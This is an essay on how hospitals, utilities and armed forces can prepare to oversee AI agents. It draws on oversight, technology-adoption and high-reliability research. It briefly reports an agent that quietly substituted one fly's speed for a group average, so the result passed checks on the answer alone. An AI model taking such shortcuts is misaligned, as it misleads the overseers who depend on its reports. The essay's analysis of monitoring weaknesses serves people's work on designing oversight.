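# Organisational readiness to oversee AI agents in hospitals, utilities and defence

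## What does it mean for an institution to be ready to oversee an AI agent?

Hospitals, electricity and water utilities, and armed forces have begun to give AI agents work that people used to do. An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and carries out a series of actions in other systems, such as a records database or a scheduling program, without a person starting each step. Agents make mistakes, and institutions mostly rely on their staff to catch them. Oversight is the work of noticing that an agent is wrong, stopping or correcting it, and learning from the error. Readiness means having the staff, roles, procedures and practice for oversight in place before the agent starts work.

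Rules on AI often require only that a person be present. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that hardly anyone specifies what such oversight should consist of, and that badly designed oversight can make someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A job title that includes "oversight" is therefore little evidence that an institution is ready to oversee an AI agent.

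### One discharge, arranged two ways

An advisory system is software that predicts or recommends and leaves the action to a person. Discharging a patient from hospital illustrates how an agent differs. A patient who is medically fit to leave hospital may still need a walker, visits from a physiotherapist or a bed in a nursing facility, and someone, usually a case manager, has to arrange these.

NYU Langone Health's *Faster Discharge Planning Has Potential to Reduce Patient Stress* describes an advisory system that researchers at the New York hospital system built for part of this job. One AI component condenses the doctor's admission note into a short summary of seven risk factors, such as the patient's living situation. Another uses the summary to predict whether the patient will need a skilled nursing facility. A case manager reads the prediction, decides whether to believe it, and makes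 the phone calls.

TransformativeMed, a software company, advertises an agent that acts on a physiotherapist's notes. In its example, the agent reads that a patient needs therapy at home three times a week for two weeks, and a walker with a seat. It creates the tasks, sets their due dates, updates the discharge plan and drafts the orders for the medical team to sign. If something is missing, it messages the physiotherapist and updates the plan with the answer. The company says this takes the case manager zero minutes, which is a sales claim rather than a measurement. Still, the example fairly illustrates what "agent" means in practice, because the agent completes every step except the signing of orders without waiting for anyone's approval.

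Now suppose both systems miss that the patient lives alone. The advisory system produces a low score, and a case manager who has met the patient can ignore it, because nothing has happened yet. With the agent, the mistake is already in the plan and due dates that other staff are working from. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly write that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. A failure of an advisory system can therefore show that staff accept bad advice, but not how they cope when a system has already acted.

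Staufer and colleagues set four conditions for counting a product as an agent. It must work with little human input, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, change things in its environment as well as converse, and cope with loosely worded instructions across related tasks. The last condition is stricter than oversight requires, since an agent that only arranges discharges can still send someone home to an empty flat. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* rightly keeps the agent's degree of freedom separate from the definition, since the same discharge agent could wait for a signature at every step or at none.

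Some systems are close to the line between agents and advisory systems. At Duke University's hospitals, according to the innovation institute DIHI, software wrote discharge notes on patients' social needs for 13,491 hospital stays between November 2025 and March 2026. The software resembles an agent because nobody had to start each note. But the notes are for a team preparing its follow-up calls and change little until someone on that team reads them, so for oversight purposes the software is an advisory system.

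### What overseers do, and when

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. In their example, an AI tool marks possible bleeding on head scans. A radiologist notices that the tool has flagged a healthy scan, judges that the error endangers the patient, and overrides the tool. This protects only that patient, but a clinical safety officer, who sees many cases, may find that the tool keeps making the same mistake. A clinical lead may then suspend the tool for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor.

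One person can often notice a problem, judge it and stop the agent. Learning from the problem usually involves others, because it takes someone who sees the pattern and has the power to change the system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which involves retraining or redesigning the system, and from compliance oversight, which involves enforcing regulations and contracts. If the discharge agent gets a patient's walker wrong on Tuesday, the hospital has learned from the mistake only if something about the process is different on Wednesday.

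An institution can place its overseers before each action, during the run or after it.

When each action needs approval, the agent stops until a person says yes. That person must be free at that moment, know the task well enough to recognise a plausible mistake, and be able to see what the action will change. The work of reviewing grows with every action the agent proposes. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, note that agents lose much of their practical value if people must review everything they do. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany. Several expected what the researchers call "second-order workload", the work of checking, correcting and managing a system that does the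 original work. These were mostly predictions rather than experience, so they suggest where the time might go but not how much of it.

Approvers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An approver who has just seen two hundred sound requests may not check the next one carefully. Passi and Singh conclude that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

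Live monitoring means watching the agent while it works and stepping in when it goes wrong. It demands sustained attention, which people are bad at giving to a screen where little happens, and quick interpretation, because the agent keeps acting while the overseer thinks. A cue that a specialist can read at a glance helps, but a full log of the agent's activity doesn't solve the problem. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, a researcher checked an agent's analysis of walking fruit flies by plotting the movement of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines do not alternate, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. Hospitals and utilities would need people who know the work to find equivalent cues. Even a good cue can miss some errors, such as one that shifts every label by one video frame, which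 can leave the leg plot looking plausible.

Checking an agent's work afterwards means reconstructing what it did. This requires usable records and the time to read them, and it comes too late to stop anything irreversible. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which researchers asked it to name the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and following them would have meant reading 7,230 words. Checking only the answer can mislead. In the fruit fly laboratory, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of flies. It used one fly's speed for the whole group, and the result happened to be close enough to the true average to pass. Reviewers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

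Few institutions will want the same form of oversight for everything an agent does. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a paper on kidney care, proposes sorting an agent's actions by clinical risk into those it may carry out automatically, those a clinician must confirm, and those that require escalation to someone with the authority to act on the concern. Passi and Singh call such preparation "steering", which includes limits on the data an agent can reach and on what it can spend. Good steering reduces the attention staff must give the agent later, but it relies on them foreseeing how the agent will fail.

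### What makes oversight effective

Passi and Singh say overseers need four things: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its steps as well as its results, control over what it may access or change, and the ability to intervene in time. In the products Passi and Singh observed, builders tended to provide the ability to intervene but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to make than a usable account of what the agent has done.

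Gaube and colleagues derive a similar list differently, by setting out what monitoring and intervention each require. Monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds only if a workable intervention exists at that moment and the overseer is able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness and coordination with others. Passi and Singh's four components don't obviously cover willingness or the downsides of intervening. Both matter, because a nurse with full permission to halt the discharge agent may still hesitate when halting it delays a dozen other patients.

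The two works agree on the main point, that overseers must see and understand what an agent is doing before they can decide to stop it. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. The works also agree that the organisation has to provide much of what overseers need, including time, training and authority. Without that support, the overseer becomes what Passi and Singh, borrowing a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, call a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a failure that others shaped.

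This agreement should count for less than two independent findings would, because Gaube and colleagues cite earlier work by Passi, and both sets of arguments rely on Elish. The case material in *The Oversight Fallacy* comes from one laboratory. *Keeping an Eye on AI* grew out of a 2025 research seminar and applies its template to four cases: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. Neither paper compares institutions that have these components with institutions that lack them. The papers offer a well-reasoned list of requirements, but whether meeting them leads to fewer missed errors is a separate empirical question.

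### Agents at work in late 2026

Hospitals have adopted agents most widely for administrative work. Universal Health Services, an American hospital chain, uses an AI voice agent to telephone patients after discharge. Becker's Hospital Review's *Breaking the discharge bottleneck* reports that the chain tried the agent at two facilities, expanded to 14 and then introduced it at all 29 of its acute care hospitals. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* reports that agents at Ochsner Health continuously review the patient lists of primary care providers, and that Duke Health plans to have agents handle scheduling requests in cardiology. Vendors want to extend the use of AI in hospitals. In *Introducing Scale for Hospital Operations* (2026), Scale AI announced five applications for work such as sorting referrals and investigating safety events, with agents to follow. Evidence lags well behind adoption. *Clinical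 AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) found that most research on these systems still consists of technical validation, prototypes and conceptual frameworks, and that few studies follow them through routine care.

Utilities mostly use AI to forecast and to rank. *AI in the Power Sector*, an overview by the trade publication Utility Dive, lists demand and weather forecasting, vegetation management, equipment inspection and customer service. In most of these uses, a person makes the final decision. Regulators are not sure how far utilities have gone in using AI. On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission gave the state's electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations. The order covers predictions, recommendations and decisions, so it groups agents with advisory systems. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*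 (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. If this one expert is right, most utilities cannot check an AI system's work afterwards.

Armed forces publish much less. The systems that have drawn public scrutiny are mainly targeting programs. Although their consequences can be grave, these systems are advisory, because they propose targets and a person decides whether to strike.

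### Ready to adopt, ready to oversee

An institution can be very good at introducing AI agents but poor at overseeing them. Research on technology adoption has studied readiness to adopt at length. This is whether an institution has the money, working data, committed managers and willing staff to bring a new system into use. The voice agent's expansion from two hospitals to 29 is evidence of this kind of readiness, but it doesn't show who reviews the calls or what happens when the agent gives a patient bad advice.

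Adoption and oversight can conflict. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. Such targets would make an adoption project look successful while weakening the checks it depends on. A buyer also cannot assume that the supplier has dealt with safety. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and only four of the 30 products came with safety evaluations specific to the agent. Their index leaves out products built for a single field, so hospital software may do better, but a hospital would have to ask the supplier.

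Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. This is the right final test, but it is slow, because a single institution may go years without a serious accident whether its oversight is good or bad. Four other measures show sooner whether oversight works.

Suppose the discharge agent handles 1,000 patients in three months and gets 20 of them wrong, and staff catch 15 of those errors, or 75 percent, before the patient leaves. The hospital knows only about the 15. To learn about the other five, it has to re-examine discharges that nobody complained about or plant errors on purpose. Time to detection runs from the agent's wrong action to the moment someone notices, and time to stop runs from then until the agent can no longer repeat or extend the mistake. If the agent orders the wrong equipment at 9 a.m., a nurse notices at 1 p.m. and the hospital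 cuts the agent's access at 3 p.m., time to detection is four hours and time to stop is two. Repeat errors are errors of a kind the institution had already recorded, and they come closest to a direct measure of learning.

These measures need to be paired with a count of false alarms, because staff who reject everything catch every error but get no use from the agent. A system's overall accuracy can't replace any of these measures. NYU Langone Health reports that its tool for predicting which patients will go on to skilled nursing facilities is 88 percent accurate. Only about 15 percent of its patients do, so if the test patients were typical, a tool that always answered "no" would have been about 85 percent accurate.

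Research on technology adoption and on high-reliability organisations leads to nine claims about what kinds of organisation do well on such measures. Each claim could turn out to be false. High-reliability organisations run hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect.

Staffing:

- Workload claim: reviewers miss more errors once an agent produces more actions than they have time to check.
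- Skill claim: reviewers who still practise the task without the agent catch more of its errors.
- Independent checker claim: institutions find failures sooner where they pay people to check and do not judge those people on output.

Roles:

- Named owner claim: failures go unnoticed for less time where every agent is on a register with one person answerable for it.
- Authority claim: reviewers step in earlier when they may reject or stop the agent's work without asking permission.
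- Supplier claim: institutions find a loss of performance sooner where the contract sets out who monitors the agent, retests it after updates and reports faults.

Escalation:

- Warning route claim: warnings change decisions when they appear where people make the decision and someone must answer them.
- Rehearsed stop claim: harm is smaller where staff have practised stopping the agent and working without it.
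- Near-miss claim: organisations that record and act on small errors have fewer serious ones.

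## What do studies of technology adoption say about safe oversight?

Researchers began studying technology adoption to find out why staff took up some expensive computer systems and ignored others. Several of the nine claims draw on their answers, which cover staffing, training and management support. But most of this research set out to explain why people use systems rather than how they oversee them.

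### Five frameworks and what they predict

The unified theory of acceptance and use of technology deals with individual users. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, built it by comparing eight earlier models on data from four organisations over six months. The theory's four main variables are whether people expect the system to help them at work, how easy they expect it to be, whether people who matter to them think they should use it, and whether they have the equipment and support they need. The earlier models explained between 17 and 53 percent of the variation in how strongly people intended to use a new system. The unified model explained 69 percent, and 70 percent in two organisations not used to build it. Those figures are high for a theory of human behaviour, but they concern intention and use, so a nurse could score highly on all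 four variables without ever checking what a discharge agent had done. The paper left the consequences for the organisation to later research.

*A theory of organizational readiness for change* (Weiner, 2009) defines readiness as a state of mind that members of an organisation share. It consists of change commitment, their joint resolve to make a particular change, and change efficacy, their joint belief that they can. Commitment depends on how much people value the change, and efficacy depends on whether they think they know what it demands, have the resources for it and face circumstances that allow it. In the theory, readiness leads to consistent, skilful early use of whatever the organisation is introducing. Weiner warns that it doesn't guarantee better quality or safety, and that staff can overestimate their abilities. Readiness in this sense differs from readiness for oversight, because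 staff who feel sure they can supervise an agent count as ready even if nobody has given them the hours to do it. It is also unclear how well this feeling predicts events. *Implementing the organizational readiness for change survey* (2024) reports that the 12-item questionnaire based on the theory still needs work on its predictive validity.

The technology-organisation-environment framework, which Louis Tornatzky and Mitchell Fleischer introduced in 1990, sorts the influences on an organisation's decision to adopt a technology into features of the technology (such as reliability), the organisation (such as money and skills) and its surroundings (such as regulation). Ali, Prikshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI adoption in healthcare organisations* that the framework doesn't explain how these three groups of influences affect one another.

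The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research has a similar gap, which its creators acknowledge. *Fostering implementation of health services research findings into practice* (Damschroder, Aron and colleagues, 2009) draws on 19 existing models to list 37 factors in five domains: the innovation, the outside world, the organisation, the individuals involved and the process of introducing the innovation. *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback* (Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues, 2022) expands the list to 48 factors and 19 sub-factors after a survey of users. These include general staffing levels, access to training, and a culture in which people feel safe to speak up and use data to improve. The framework's outcome is whether the organisation succeeds in putting the innovation into practice.

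Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues developed the NASSS framework (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability) in response to health technology projects that start well and then fade. For *Beyond Adoption* (2017), they reviewed 28 earlier frameworks and followed six British programmes for up to three years, with more than 400 hours of observation and 165 interviews. One programme offered satellite trackers to people with cognitive impairment who wandered from home. Of 11 eligible people, seven agreed to take part and three were still using the device at the end of the 18-month study. NASSS has seven domains: the illness, the technology, its value, the people who must adopt it, the organisation, the wider context, and adaptation over time. Users rate each as simple, complicated or complex. Programmes that were complex in several domains rarely, if ever, became routine.

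### What recent studies of AI measured

Ali and colleagues used the technology-organisation-environment framework to study AI in health care. They interviewed 29 clinical leaders, technology specialists and policy experts in several countries about advisory systems. Six conditions emerged as important:

- clarity about who carries the risk
- national digital infrastructure
- a workable financial case
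- the ability to combine technical and clinical skills
- an understandable basis for the system's output
- sound data

Ali and colleagues concluded that technical quality affects adoption only where the organisation has matching capabilities and the rules settle who is accountable. This is relevant to the Named owner claim, since confusion over responsibility seems to put hospitals off adopting AI. The interviews couldn't show whether the same confusion lets errors go unnoticed, and they included few frontline staff, who would do most of the checking.

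Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital Human Resource Managers' Perspectives on Organizational Readiness for Generative AI Skills*, interviewed 15 managers at two large Chinese hospitals by telephone. The managers said staff were already experimenting with generative AI, although the hospitals lacked approved systems and clear rules. They wanted training in phases and by role, rather than one compulsory standard for everyone. Staff use that begins before such systems and rules exist matters for oversight, because a hospital can't check the output of a tool it doesn't know its staff are using. The interviews date from early 2025, so conditions at these hospitals may have changed a good deal.

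A survey from outside health care found a similar pattern. Attia, Maddah and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI readiness in a humanitarian and development ecosystem*, questioned 83 staff of aid and development organisations in Qatar. On an index based on the unified theory, attitudes to adopting AI averaged 90.8 out of 100. Organisational readiness averaged 56.8, and governance and safeguards, its weakest part, averaged 43.6. The size of the gap is not very informative, because the indices came from different questions and the respondents came through professional networks. The direction is believable, though. Attia and colleagues cite a global survey from January 2026 in which 95.3 percent of humanitarian professionals had used AI tools for work, but only 9 percent reported that their organisations had integrated them.

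These three studies recorded what people thought, intended or said they did. None counted errors that staff caught or missed, or harm to anyone. *Factors that influence the implementation of AI-driven lifestyle monitoring in long-term care* (2025) also focuses on uptake, and uses the seven NASSS domains to organise its interview questions and results. Adoption research can therefore suggest what oversight might need, but it offers almost no evidence that organisations that meet those needs catch more mistakes.

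### Could the things that raise adoption weaken checking?

Some of the variables that raise adoption may make oversight worse, which is a more serious worry than missing data. A hospital guided by the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology would try to make its agent seem useful and easy to use. But staff who expect the agent to be right have less reason to look for errors, and checking its work adds back some of the effort the hospital was trying to remove.

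Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, suggests that staff should decide what they would do before they see the AI's proposal. Herrmann expects this to make them more likely to think about the proposal and reject it where necessary. But it also adds a step to every task, so someone trying to maximise acceptance of the AI would be tempted to remove it.

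Good judgement can also count as a failure in adoption research. In one of the programmes that Greenhalgh and colleagues followed, nurses could offer video appointments to patients with heart failure. The nurses considered a physical examination essential, for instance to check for swollen legs, and in most cases they thought the risks of a remote appointment outweighed the benefits. The service ended up on hold. This is a disappointing result in a study of adoption, but a hospital concerned with oversight may want its nurses to use their judgement in this way.

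Still, like Herrmann, I would not say that distrust makes people good overseers. At a German car manufacturer that Herrmann studied, software warned plant operators of likely breakdowns. It produced many false alarms during testing, and each required an on-site inspection. Operators began to save up the warnings and decide which were urgent. When operators have little trust in a system, they may delay responding to a genuine warning.

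An agent keeps running when staff ignore it, so a sceptical case manager who never opens the discharge agent's plans oversees it less well than an enthusiast who reads them.

Some features that make an agent easier to use also make it harder to oversee, such as a button that approves 20 discharge plans at once. Others make checking easier too, such as a screen that shows each plan beside the physiotherapist's note. The objection applies most strongly to the first kind of feature. It hardly applies to training and technical support, which could help people both to use an agent and to question it.

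Herrmann argues that excessive trust is dangerous but doesn't measure its effects, and the adoption studies don't test this claim either. Experiments on automation bias test it directly. For now, a high acceptance score shouldn't count as evidence that oversight is either safe or unsafe.

### Does continued use cover the problem?

The objection arguably applies more to the unified theory than to the broader frameworks. NASSS includes a question about how well an organisation detects critical events and adapts to the unexpected. Greenhalgh and colleagues also warn that automation can reduce the time staff have to talk to each other, hide important trends in data and bypass clinical judgement. The updated implementation framework includes collecting and discussing information about how well an innovation works, and modifying the innovation or the workplace in response. *A blueprint for transformation*,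 a review for hospital executives by Reddy, Braga and colleagues, makes continuous evaluation one of five areas of planning.

These frameworks contain many of the ingredients of oversight, but the outcome they use to judge success can favour unsafe systems. *Conceptualizing outcomes for use with the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR)* (Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues, 2022) defines sustainment as the extent to which an innovation remains in place over the long term. By that measure, a discharge agent that stays in use for five years is a success even if it sends some patients home without walkers, and a hospital that discovers the fault and withdraws the agent after a month does badly.

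Damschroder and colleagues class effects on patients and staff, including safety, as innovation outcomes, and place the causes of those outcomes outside their framework. A researcher could use the framework's factors to study missed errors, but would need to measure the errors separately and show that the factors affected them.

### Keeping the organisation in the loop

People often describe human oversight as keeping a "human in the loop". Herrmann and Pfeiffer argue for keeping the organisation in the loop as well, which means that managers and teams must keep doing certain things for as long as the AI is in use. The idea came from the car manufacturer, where Herrmann interviewed four people involved in setting up the warning software, and was developed further through a second case at a pump manufacturer. Like the warning software, the pump manufacturer's system was advisory. It flagged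 unusual sensor readings from customers' pumps, and service technicians and data analysts worked out together what the readings meant.

Herrmann describes eight continuing practices. Managers set rules about who may change or reject the AI's output, and they allow time to check it. Team leaders prepare staff to use that freedom. Staff record and discuss the AI's shortcomings, knowing that colleagues and supervisors will support them when they challenge it. When someone overrides the AI, others whose work depends on its output need to understand why. For example, if a plant operator cancels an alarm, the repair team needs to understand the reason.

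The remaining practices concern change. Managers watch for new laws, contracts or technologies that affect what the AI should do. They supervise and test the system, including after someone reconfigures it, and look for corrections that staff make repeatedly, since these suggest that the system itself needs fixing. They let staff try an adjustment before making it permanent. They also redesign the surrounding work. One suggestion is to have people decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer.

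For the discharge agent, this would mean counting how often case managers add a missing walker, finding out why the agent leaves it out, and testing the fix. These steps are close to what the Near-miss claim requires.

The car manufacturer's staff disagreed about who should be able to adjust the system. Middle managers considered restricting this to a few "key users", partly because they feared that operators would alter the warnings to reduce their own maintenance work. Operators replied that key users would be too far from the machines to judge well. Herrmann leans towards the operators' approach, partly because it gives workers more autonomy and makes better use of their experience. Those are good reasons to prefer it, but they don't establish that it would catch more faults.

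Some interviewees imagined a system closer to an agent, which would respond to a warning by scheduling the repair, assigning staff and ordering parts, while a supervisor approved each step. Herrmann expects this approval work to become monotonous and to encourage too much trust in the system. The operators added that a supervisor responsible for a series of workstations would lack the knowledge that comes from daily maintenance. Their point supports the reasoning behind the Skill claim, but it is a prediction about a system that the interviewees had only discussed.

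Herrmann gives no figures comparing breakdowns or missed faults with and without the eight practices. Herrmann and Pfeiffer found that the same management activities were relevant in published research on AI for medical images, which suggests the list isn't specific to factories. No one has tested whether following it reduces harm.

### Four variables worth carrying over

Four variables from this research seem worth keeping: slack resources, training, leadership commitment and fit with existing work. Each needs a different measure when the aim is to catch errors rather than to adopt technology.

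In adoption research, slack means the spare resources an organisation can put into a new project. Several of the organisations that Greenhalgh and colleagues studied did not seem to realise that they needed a budget for introducing and maintaining a technology beyond its purchase price. For oversight, the relevant slack is the staff time that remains after the launch. Suppose an agent prepares 60 discharge plans a day and each takes five minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take five hours. A case manager with two hours to spare can check 24, and the other 36 go through unread or after a glance. This time is hard to protect because organisations often buy agents to save staff time. Slack bears most directly on the Workload claim.

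Training usually means learning to operate the new system. In the Qatar survey, 89.2 percent of respondents called insufficient skill with data or AI tools a medium or major barrier. An overseer needs to know how to operate the agent, recognise its mistakes and do the task without it. A hospital could test this by planting errors in discharge plans and seeing who finds them, which would reveal much more than attendance at a training course.

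Leadership commitment is the variable most likely to mislead. Weiner notes that staff may value a change because their managers support it, which helps adoption. But a chief executive who has publicly promised savings from an agent may be very committed to it and unwilling to hear that it is failing. Oversight depends on leaders' commitment to the people who check the agent. A better test of this than the executive's enthusiasm is how the organisation treated the last person who stopped the agent, especially if nothing was wrong.

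The updated implementation framework includes compatibility with existing workflows, systems and processes. An agent can fit so smoothly into existing work that people stop noticing it, so for oversight, checking the agent has to fit as well. Reviewing the agent's plans is part of the job when they appear in the list that case managers already go through each morning, but if it requires a separate login, it will probably be the first task they drop on a busy day.

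## What do organisations that rarely fail do differently, and how good is the evidence?

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, then at the University of California, Berkeley, first studied high-reliability organisations in the mid-1980s. These organisations do dangerous work every day but almost never have the disasters one would expect. The researchers watched them at work to find out why, and several of the nine claims come from what they saw.

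### On the flight deck

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) said they were studying grid operations at the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, US air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. They later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The 1987 article is mostly about the carriers and draws on time aboard two ships under four captains.

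Aircraft carriers have a good safety record despite dangerous conditions. Aircraft land on a short, moving deck among fuel and live weapons, many of the crew are about 20 years old, and almost the whole crew changes every 40 months or so. The researchers attributed the safety record largely to overlapping checks, constant training, and authority that moves to whoever can see the problem.

The arresting gear shows how the checks overlap. A landing aircraft hooks a cable, and the crew must set four engines below deck to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen while the teams call out the settings. Experienced listeners don't follow every word, but react at once to anything that doesn't fit. By April 1987 the USS Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, and had lost no aircraft to a recorded setting error.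 But the Navy did not document wrong settings that someone corrected in time. The figures therefore show that errors almost never went uncorrected, but not how many the listeners caught, which a designer of oversight would most like to know.

The Authority claim was originally about Navy flight decks. The Navy has a steep hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck must suspend flights if they see a danger, without asking anyone. Superiors may criticise the decision afterwards, but they don't punish sailors for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate those who were right.

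Training never stopped, and nearly everyone aboard was teaching someone while learning a job themselves. Most officers could do several jobs besides their own. If a unit failed, the Navy relied mainly on these people to step in, and less on other units that normally worked below capacity. On one ship the Navy cut pre-deployment training by two weeks to save money, and the researchers judged the risks to crew and equipment to be visibly higher. This is an impression of a single ship rather than a count, but it is one of the few times they could watch a practice weaken and see what followed.

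### Five principles

In 1999 the organisational researchers Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed such observations into five principles, which Weick and Sutcliffe later popularised. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich describes the practices that go with them in *Robust human organizations* (2019):

- Preoccupation with failure: staff report near misses, and managers take a long spell without any as a sign that people have stopped looking.
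- Reluctance to simplify: people with different backgrounds regularly argue against the accepted explanation of an event.
- Sensitivity to operations: a small group always follows what the system is doing, and asks whether its known inputs explain its behaviour.
- Commitment to resilience: teams rehearse surprises, which includes forming a new team at short notice for a problem that has no procedure.
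- Deference to expertise, which the 1999 paper called under-specification of structures: staff circulate news of an anomaly throughout the organisation rather than up a fixed reporting line, so that it reaches someone who understands it.

Some of this applies easily to AI agents. If case managers correct nothing in the discharge agent's plans for a month, a manager preoccupied with failure would check whether they are reviewing the plans carefully before concluding that the agent works well.

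Bourrier (2011) recalls in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* that the Berkeley group declined to make recommendations, and that Rochlin came to prefer the term "reliability-seeking" because "high reliability" sounds like a standard that an organisation has met. Companies and hospitals have since made the name a mark of excellence, so a hospital that calls itself a high-reliability organisation may be describing a goal rather than a result it has achieved.

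### Accidents that good staff can't prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already reached a gloomier conclusion from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that the design of some systems leads to accidents however careful their staff are. *Normal Accidents* (1984) calls these accidents "normal" and attributes them to two properties of such systems. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly, or so rigidly, that there is little time to intervene. In a system with both, small failures combine faster than anyone can work out what is happening. Extra safeguards may not help, since each adds parts that can interact.

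In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons. One of his cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so this safeguard rang the bell that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer who knew the order was a mistake stopped them by driving onto the runway.

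Sagan found that back-up systems, discipline and learning from trial and error, which high-reliability researchers valued, had not made the arsenal safe, partly because embarrassment and internal politics had limited what the military learned from its near misses. He still judged the military less harshly than Perrow's theory might suggest, concluding that it had done better than anyone should have expected, though worse than the public knew.

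In a later paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan warned that adding guards to nuclear sites can make them less secure, partly because each guard may rely on the others to stay alert. The same could happen if a hospital has two people approve every discharge plan. The second reviewer may assume that the first has read the plan and sign it without checking.

High-reliability researchers disputed that they had lost the argument. La Porte presented their work as a follow-up to Perrow's, because it asked how some organisations have fewer accidents than Perrow's theory predicts. Perrow rejected this, and suspected the Berkeley group of growing too close to the people it studied. Bourrier points out that the two sides also used different material. Perrow and Sagan worked mainly from documents written after something had gone wrong, whereas the Berkeley group observed routine work, so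 each side was likely to reach the conclusion it did.

### The engineers' objections

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticise both normal accident theory and high reliability theory from the standpoint of safety engineering. They note that Sagan's near misses could equally show how lucky the military was or how well its defences worked, and that neither theory offers a way to decide which.

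They criticise Perrow for sorting whole industries rather than particular designs. His chart shows nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, and manufacturing as neither. Yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, airliners rarely crash, and oil refineries, which count as manufacturing, have many accidents. Perrow conceded that he might have placed industries on the chart partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

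According to Leveson and colleagues, high-reliability researchers made a similar mistake when they treated air traffic control as tightly coupled. Controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors to leave time to correct mistakes. This is probably the most useful idea in the dispute for anyone deploying an agent, because it means an institution can choose how tightly coupled its systems are. A hospital could hold the discharge agent's orders for an hour before they take effect, which would lose some speed but give staff time to notice a missing walker.

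Leveson and colleagues also argue that a reliable system can be unsafe. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 although every part worked as specified. Its legs sent a stray signal as they unfolded, which engineers had expected, but the software treated it as a sign of landing and shut off the engines. An AI agent that handles hospital discharges could likewise follow its instructions perfectly and still send home a patient whose only carer went into hospital that morning. A record of correctly completed tasks would not reveal the problem.

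The lowest-ranking sailor's famous authority looks less transferable on their analysis. The sailor only has authority to abort a landing, which is nearly always safe on an open sea. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of another aircraft. So the Authority claim needs the condition that stopping leaves things safe. Stopping the discharge agent mostly leaves patients waiting, but stopping a grid agent halfway through a switching sequence might leave the network worse off than letting it finish.

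Their last objection is that the organisations in the original research were unusually stable. They knew almost everything about their technology, and it changed slowly. Safety also competed with few other goals, since a carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather. Rochlin and colleagues had described the carrier as far from stable, but they mainly meant its people. Both descriptions can be right, because a carrier's crew changes constantly while working with equipment that the Navy understands well. A hospital with an AI agent is in nearly the opposite position. Its case managers may stay for years, while the supplier can replace the underlying model in an afternoon. The carrier's methods of passing on experience would therefore help the hospital less than they helped the Navy, because some of that experience would be about an agent that has since changed.

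### A hospital, a grid and a targeting system

Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling, are still useful when applied to particular systems, as Leveson and colleagues recommend. His chart in *Accidents, Normal* includes power grids and military early warning but no hospitals. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, in its summary of *Normal Accidents*, says that many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but that only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

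The discharge agent is fairly complex because it writes to records that nurses, pharmacists and transport staff all use, so one wrong entry can appear in several places. But it is loosely coupled compared with most hospital work. Hours usually pass between the plan and the patient's departure, and staff can cancel a wheelchair by phone. An agent that adjusted drug infusions in intensive care would be tightly coupled, even though it might run in the same building and come from the same supplier.

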